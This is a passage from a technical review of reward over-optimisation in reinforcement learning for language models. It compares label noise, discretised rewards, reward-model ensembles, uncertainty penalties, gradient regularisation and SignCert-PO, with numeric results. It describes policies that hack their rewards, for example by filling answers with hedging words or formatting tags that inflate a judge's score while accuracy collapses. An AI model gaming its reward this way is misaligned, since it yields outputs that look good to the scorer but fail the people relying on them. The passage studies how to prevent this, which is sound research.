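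Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself generated the wrong answers in Shao and colleagues' data. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them by hand and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checking software did not recognise a correct answer written in a different format. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists, and used GPT-5 to catch matches that the software missed. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

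They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong answers. Compared with training on correct answers, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on the competition problems in AIME and AMC. Accuracy was no better than when they rewarded the model only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in accuracy grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

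The training curves resemble over-optimisation. The average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong answers than with the correct ones, because the policy already tended to make those mistakes. The trained policy did somewhat better than its starting model with a single attempt per problem, but its solve rate with several attempts was up to 6.1 points lower. These results partly support the earlier finding that wrong labels can improve a Qwen model, but they contradict the claim that wrong labels are nearly as good as correct ones.

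Zhu and Kang also tested random answer keys, in which the answer might be an arbitrary whole number from 1 to 1,000, and accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the starting model. Shao and colleagues drew a new random reward for every response, whereas a random answer key stays the same each time a problem comes up and rewards the right answer only by coincidence.

Mistakes made by people did similar harm. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters did 5.7 to 12.1 points worse when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. PGFC, a method that corrects for random flips, gave no consistent improvement and remained 5.1 to 16.3 points behind training on corrected data. This is expected if the errors follow a pattern, because error rates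 don't identify which answers are wrong.

### Errors inside a learned reward

A learned reward model can turn random mistakes in its training labels into a lasting pattern of errors. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) added 15% label noise to the preference data for a proxy with 1.1 billion parameters. They then trained policies against it using their own method and their earlier baselines, including plain PPO, a KL penalty and ensembles. Every method reached a lower gold score than with the original labels. They tested only one size of proxy and show the results as curves without numbers, so the size of the loss is unclear. But if random label errors acted as a helpful regulariser, one would expect gold scores to rise.

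Some errors last for a while and then change, because the reward model is still learning. In *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to look at small parts of an image while a second network learned to recognise the digit in the image and supplied the reward. When they replaced that network with a fully trained one, the policy learned faster and reached higher accuracy. (They call this replacement "reward hacking", which is unrelated to the usual meaning.) The partly trained network's errors lasted long enough to mislead the policy, and the policy's poor choices gave the network worse data to learn from.

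Ranking accuracy alone does not show whether a reward's errors come from independent noise or from the reward model itself. Dai and colleagues measured ranking accuracy separately for responses that resembled the reward model's training data and for responses containing words that were very unlikely there. In one run, the proxy ranked 75.9% of pairs correctly for the familiar responses but only 58.1% for the unfamiliar ones. Two other runs showed drops of 9 and 16 points. If scores are normally distributed, independent noise would have to be about 2.7 times their spread to cause the drop from 75.9% to 58.1%. A policy could overcome that noise with roughly eight times as many responses, but more responses would not overcome the reward model's own errors, because those stay the same every time a response is scored.

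## How does noise compare with other ways to limit over-optimisation?

The main alternatives to noise either reduce the reward for score differences that look unreliable or steer training towards different solutions. Several of them have produced larger gains on learned rewards than noise has. But those experiments measured each method's improvement over ordinary training and did not test reward noise, so they don't show how the method would compare with noise on the same reward model.

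### Merging scores that barely differ

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, remove small differences between scores, which is the reverse of adding noise. They argue that reward models are oversensitive, meaning they give different scores to equally good responses. For the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", the reward model Skywork V1 scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who did not win a title that year, scored −18.8, above Farah. A policy can learn these differences because they stay the same each time the responses are scored.

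The usual measure, ranking accuracy on pairs with a clear winner, does not detect this fault, so Viswanathan and colleagues use two measures. Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two responses scores higher, and specificity is the chance that two equally good responses get the same score. For both, score gaps below some tolerance count as ties.

Their theorem concerns a simple model in which quality $u$ is 0 or 1 and the score is $u+\eta$, where $\eta$ is a fixed error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Good responses then score between 0.5 and 1.5 and bad ones between −0.5 and 0.5. With a tolerance of $\epsilon$, the raw scores have a discriminative ability of $1-\epsilon^2/2$ and a specificity of $\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$. The average of the two is

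$$\tfrac12+\epsilon-\tfrac34\epsilon^2,$$

which peaks at $\epsilon=2/3$ with a value of 5/6. Replacing every score above 0.5 with 1 and every other score with 0 makes both measures perfect.

The theorem shows that suitable thresholds exist, but a developer still has to find them. It also leaves out the errors that matter most for over-optimisation, where a bad response outscores a good one. Without such errors, a policy that fully maximised the raw score would still write good responses. The only harm is that the policy optimises for differences that don't matter, which is a problem when a KL penalty or a training budget limits how far it can move.

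Viswanathan and colleagues also analyse normally distributed errors, which do allow wrong rankings. If the quality gap between a good and a bad response is twice the standard deviation of the errors, raw scores rank the two correctly 92% of the time and wrongly 8% of the time. With a threshold halfway between the two average scores, the ranking is right 71% of the time, wrong 2.5% and tied 27%. Discretising thus turns most of the wrong rankings into ties, but also many of the right ones.

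### How dropout enters the method

The practical method scores each response once as usual and then four more times with 2% dropout in the reward model. The spread of the extra scores gives a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each score $r_i$. If the errors are normal, the probability that two true scores lie within a distance $\Delta$ of each other is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-(r_i-r_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-(r_i-r_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

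where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The algorithm groups responses so that every pair in a cluster exceeds a minimum probability $p^*$. It then ranks the clusters by average score and uses the rank as the reward.

For Skywork V1, the settings were $\Delta=10$ and $p^*=0.8$. Suppose three right answers to the Wimbledon question have scores of −1.3, −8.2 and −15.4, each with a dropout standard deviation of 1. The first two have a 99% probability of being within 10 points of each other, so they merge. The third is close enough to the second but not to the first, so it stays separate and gets a lower reward.

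Under this formula, greater uncertainty makes two scores less likely to merge. If the standard deviations were 5 instead of 1, the probability for −1.3 and −8.2 would fall to 66%, too low for them to merge. Scores more than $\Delta$ apart never reach a probability of one half, however uncertain they are. The dropout passes can therefore prevent a merger but never cause one, and whether scores merge depends mostly on the fixed distance $\Delta$. This may be why using 3, 4, 8 or 12 passes made almost no difference. A fixed distance with no dropout might work about as well, but the baselines did not include it.

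On a benchmark of questions with several right answers, clustering raised the average of specificity and discriminative ability by 1.5 to 11.4 points for all four reward models tested. The largest gain was for GRM, whose specificity rose from 41.4% to 78.5% while its discriminative ability fell from 97.0% to 82.6%. The closest thing to a direct comparison with randomness in the reward is a test on the same benchmark, without policy training. Averaging four dropout scores did no better than using the raw score for three of the models and lowered GRM's average from 69.2% to 63.3%.

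### What happened in training

Viswanathan and colleagues first built a reward with a known flaw. They trained reward models on a mixture of comparisons, where 80% or 90% favoured responses that followed the instructions and the rest favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw score from the 80% mixture filled its answers with hedges and followed instructions less successfully. With discretised scores, the policy hedged less and kept most of its success at following instructions. Clipping extreme scores worked well with the 90% mixture but failed badly with the 80% one. Each result is an average over three runs.

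They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on four public reward models, using two strengths of KL penalty and three runs per setting. Tests of instruction following and mathematics gave 24 comparisons. Discretising raised the score by more than one standard deviation in ten of them, and they report no significant losses in the others.

That summary obscures a large loss with Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, where average accuracy on MATH fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because in one discretised run the model answered the example questions in its prompt instead of the real one. This failure raised the standard deviation to 28 points, so the drop does not count as significant. The same kind of failure also occurred with raw scores. With ArmoRM and the stronger penalty, accuracy was 20.8% with raw scores and 45.1% with discretised scores. Much of the benefit of discretising may therefore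 come from fewer failed runs, but three runs per setting are too few to measure how often runs fail.

In the earlier two-response example, merging the scores of 1 and 1.2 would give both responses the same reward. The policy would keep writing each half the time, for an average gold score of 0.5, whereas under independent noise it still learns to write the bad one. But merging would equally stop the policy from learning a correct preference of the same size.

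### Does this contradict the results with noise?

ReDit also reported better policies after adding small random numbers to right-or-wrong rewards. Adding noise to values that take only a few levels is called dithering. It seems odd that adding noise to discrete rewards and making continuous rewards discrete would both help.

The findings are consistent with the same aim, which is that the policy shouldn't learn to prefer some equally good answers over others. A right-or-wrong reward already gives these answers equal scores, and ReDit's noise keeps their average scores equal because it is drawn afresh each time. An oversensitive reward model consistently gives some of them higher scores, and discretising removes these fixed differences. ReDit's noise had no clear effect when Wei and colleagues added it to a learned reward. This is what one would expect if fixed differences are the problem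 there, since the noise averages out and leaves them in place.

The two methods do conflict over tied groups. Wei and colleagues add noise to groups of equal rewards because they consider them wasted training steps, while discretising deliberately creates more such groups. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that this could slow learning and lower the best performance a model reaches. A developer could test this by discretising a learned reward and comparing training with and without noise added to the ranks. If the noisy version learned faster and reached the same gold score, tied groups would be a real drawback of discretising.

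### Subtracting disagreement instead of sampling it

Scoring with a randomly picked ensemble member gives, on average, the mean of the members' scores, whereas subtracting a measure of their disagreement changes the optimisation target.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine $k$ reward models:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{penalised}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

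Suppose three reward models score a good response at 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1, and a bad one at 2.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The bad response has the higher mean, 1.2 against 1.0, so training on the mean or on a random member favours it. A variance penalty with $\lambda=0.5$ lowers the bad response to 0.84 and leaves the good one at almost 1.0. Using the minimum score also ranks the good response higher, at 0.9 against 0.6. With a KL weight of 0.1, the best policy under the mean raises the odds of the bad response over the good one by a factor of 7.4, relative to the starting policy, while the best policy under the penalty raises the odds of the good response over the bad one by a factor of almost 5.

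Coste and colleagues followed the set-up of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. When a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, best-of-n over-optimised if it used the ensemble's mean reward, but not if it used the minimum or the variance penalty, even at $n=12{,}500$. Ensembles also improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single model. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss in performance, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

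Later evidence on the disagreement penalty is less favourable. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used the penalty as a baseline, with three smaller reward models whose total size matched a single one. They tested four policies on TL;DR, which involves summarising Reddit posts, and two on AlpacaFarm's general instructions. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the gold judge preferred the policy's response to a reference. The penalty did worse than ordinary training on all four TL;DR policies (6.1% against 21.0% for the smallest) and better on both AlpacaFarm policies. Splitting a fixed total size among several weak reward models may partly explain the worse TL;DR results, but using larger reward models did not help the smallest policy.

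Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain what a disagreement penalty cannot detect. Let each of $J$ judges have an error of variance $\sigma^2$, with an average correlation of $\rho$ between judges. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

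With five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging lowers the error variance only to 60% of a single judge's, and adding more judges cannot lower it below 50%. As the correlation approaches 1, the judges' disagreement approaches zero, but averaging no longer reduces their error. The disagreement penalty is therefore weakest when the judges share an error.

If every judge overrates long answers by 2 points, their scores are exactly what accurate judges would give if long answers really were 2 points better. No method that uses only these scores can distinguish the two cases, so correcting the error requires outside evidence of quality.

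Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five judges in best-of-32 on school mathematics problems. On 120 test problems, the plain mean picked a correct answer 12 times, the disagreement penalty 13 times and the best single judge 9 times. No rule was reliably better than the mean. The mean beat single judges by an average of 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. This is a weak test of the penalty because the generator solved only 3% of problems per attempt and no policy was trained, but it gives no reason to prefer the penalty to the mean.

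A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained one to output a mean and a standard deviation for each score. They trained the policy on the mean minus a penalty, rather than sampling the reward from this distribution, which would be another form of zero-mean noise. The penalty grows with the overlap between a response's distribution and those of up to 10,000 earlier responses. The gold score began to fall at around 3,000 steps with this method, at about 1,500 with an ordinary reward model, and slightly after 1,500 with an ensemble of five.

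However, the gold score in that experiment came from a model trained on the other half of the same preference data, so it may share some of the proxy's errors. With the overlap measure, a new exploit that scores far above everything else would also lose reward only after the policy had produced it many times. Two distributions with a standard deviation of 1 overlap fully if their means are equal but only by 0.14 if the means are 4 points apart, so the exploit would look certain at first.

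### Penalising steep gradients

Noise might help by shaking the policy off narrow peaks in the training objective. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pursue the same aim directly. They maximise

$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the average proxy score and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's effect, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows how sharply the objective curves.

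The argument for a link with quality starts with flat peaks in the space of weights, which imply that small changes to a response do not change its proxy score much. The true reward is assumed to change gradually between similar responses, so a large jump in the proxy between two of them must be an error. If the true reward differs by at most 0.2 between two such responses and the proxy differs by more than 2, each such pair adds at least 0.22 to the reward model's training loss. The proof covers policies that choose points in a continuous space, and it is unclear how to measure the distance between two texts.

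The penalty does not change which policy is best, because the gradient, and therefore the penalty, is zero at any smooth peak. As with independent noise, any benefit must come from the path training takes. In the two-response example, the penalty is $\gamma\,(0.2\,p(1-p))^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the good response. It is largest at $p=0.5$ and zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$, so once the policy leans towards the bad response, the penalty pushes it further that way. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat but wrong regions of the reward.

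It worked well in their experiments, where they trained Qwen2.5 policies on AlpacaFarm with a learned reward model, and on GSM8K with rewards from either a small language model judge or fixed rules. All figures are percentages.

| Task and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
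| AlpacaFarm win rate, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K accuracy, model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K accuracy, model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| GSM8K accuracy, fixed rules, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K accuracy, fixed rules, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

In the runs with a model as judge, policies trained without a penalty clearly over-optimised. They wrote extra brackets and formatting tags, which raised the judge's score while accuracy collapsed. The gradient grew as this began. On AlpacaFarm, every method used early stopping and a search for its best strength, so the gradient penalty's lead there does not come only from stopping sooner. On GSM8K, the group did not tune the strength of either penalty, and a better KL weight might close some of the gap.

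The second gradient added little to the total training time. In training on MATH, it raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

Ackermann and colleagues also checked the link between flatness and accuracy. They measured sharpness by adding 32 random disturbances to the policy's weights and recording the largest drop in reward. During training on TL;DR, sharpness, gradient size and the reward model's error on the policy's current responses fell together. This result supports the idea behind noisy updates better than any experiment with reward noise does, but it doesn't show that reward noise would have the same effect.

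### Discounting advantages that could easily change sign

Ono and colleagues ask how much the reward model would have to change before a response's advantage changed sign, which would reverse the update. They consider changes only to the reward model's last layer, which multiplies a list of features $h$ by weights $w$. If $\bar h$ is the average feature list for the group, the smallest change to $w$ that can flip response $j$'s advantage $A_j$ has length

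$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$. This gives the least favourable value the advantage could take if $w$ were wrong by up to $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon=0.1$, a response with an advantage of 0.6 and a feature distance of 2 has $\Delta_j=0.3$, so its advantage shrinks to 0.4. A response with an advantage of 0.2 and a distance of 4 has $\Delta_j=0.05$, so its advantage becomes −0.2.

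The second response shows that the method can reverse an update as well as weaken it. Ono and colleagues set $\epsilon$ from the values of $\Delta_j$ in each batch so that the method reverses the updates for a chosen share of responses, which was 40% in one set of runs.

If a developer added independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight in $w$, the first response's advantage would change sign about 0.1% of the time and the second's 31% of the time. But both advantages would be unchanged on average, so the policy would eventually learn the same preferences. SignCert-PO instead uses the size of the possible disturbance to decide how far to trust each advantage. Clustering and disagreement penalties also use variation between scores as a measurement rather than passing it on to the policy.

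On TL;DR, the smallest policy, Pythia 1B, had a win rate of 21.0% with Dr. GRPO and 60.0% with SignCert-PO, with the same small KL penalty in both. Two larger policies gained less from SignCert-PO (63.6% to 72.0%, and 89.9% to 91.2%), and a fourth did slightly worse (66.9% to 66.0%). On AlpacaFarm, SignCert-PO raised the two policies' win rates from 26.9% to 48.6% and from 42.3% to 50.8%. It added almost no time per step. For Pythia 1B, its final gold score was also higher than the best score Dr. GRPO reached at any point, so stopping Dr. GRPO early would not have matched it.

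These results probably overstate the advantage over a well-tuned KL penalty. Ono and colleagues tried KL weights only up to 0.01 for Pythia 1B. Ackermann and colleagues tried weights from 0.03 to 0.08 on the same task, with the same policy size and gold model, and ordinary GRPO reached 62.2%. The two experiments used different training settings, so the comparison is loose, but a stronger KL penalty may do as well as SignCert-PO on this task. Both groups also used the gold judge to choose settings or stopping points in some experiments, which a developer without a trusted judge cannot do.

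SignCert-PO would also miss an exploit that the reward model confidently rates highly. The advantage equals $w$ times the feature difference, so $\Delta_j$ is large whenever that difference points in the direction the last layer rewards. If the reward model has learned to reward length strongly, padded answers can keep nearly their full advantage.

### The methods side by side

The gains in this table come from different reward models, tasks and baselines, so their sizes do not rank the methods.

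| Method | Change to the objective | What it needs | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | None on average in the plain policy gradient | A noise level, and more responses for the same precision | No clear effect on a learned reward in ReDit's test, which had no over-optimisation to prevent |
| Rubric Dropout | Hides random criteria at each step | A rubric with many criteria | Late gold scores 0 to 7.0 points higher, mostly from single runs |
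| KL penalty | Charges for distance from the starting policy | One setting to tune, and the starting policy's probabilities | Win rate of 52.8% against 44.2% without it (Ackermann and colleagues, 3B policy) |
| Discretised scores | Replaces scores with cluster ranks | Two settings per reward model and four extra scorings; training throughput 13% lower | Clear gains in 10 of 24 comparisons, with one failed run (Viswanathan and colleagues) |
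| Ensemble mean | Averages several scores | Several reward models | 2.8 points better than single judges in best-of-32 (Afrin and Shihab) |
| Ensemble minimum or disagreement penalty | Lowers scores where members disagree | Several reward models; the penalty also needs a strength | No over-optimisation in best-of-n up to 12,500 (Coste and colleagues) |
| Learned uncertainty penalty | Subtracts the reward model's own uncertainty | A retrained reward model and a penalty strength | Decline delayed from about 1,500 to 3,000 steps (Sun and colleagues) |
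| Gradient penalty | Same best policy, but training favours flatter peaks | A second gradient per update and a penalty strength; about 1% more time | 67.8% accuracy against 55.5% with a KL penalty and a model as judge (Ackermann and colleagues) |
| Advantage-sign robustness | Shrinks or reverses advantages that a small change to the reward model could flip | The reward model's last-layer features and one setting; almost no extra time | Win rate of 60.0% against 21.0% with the same weak KL penalty (Ono and colleagues) |
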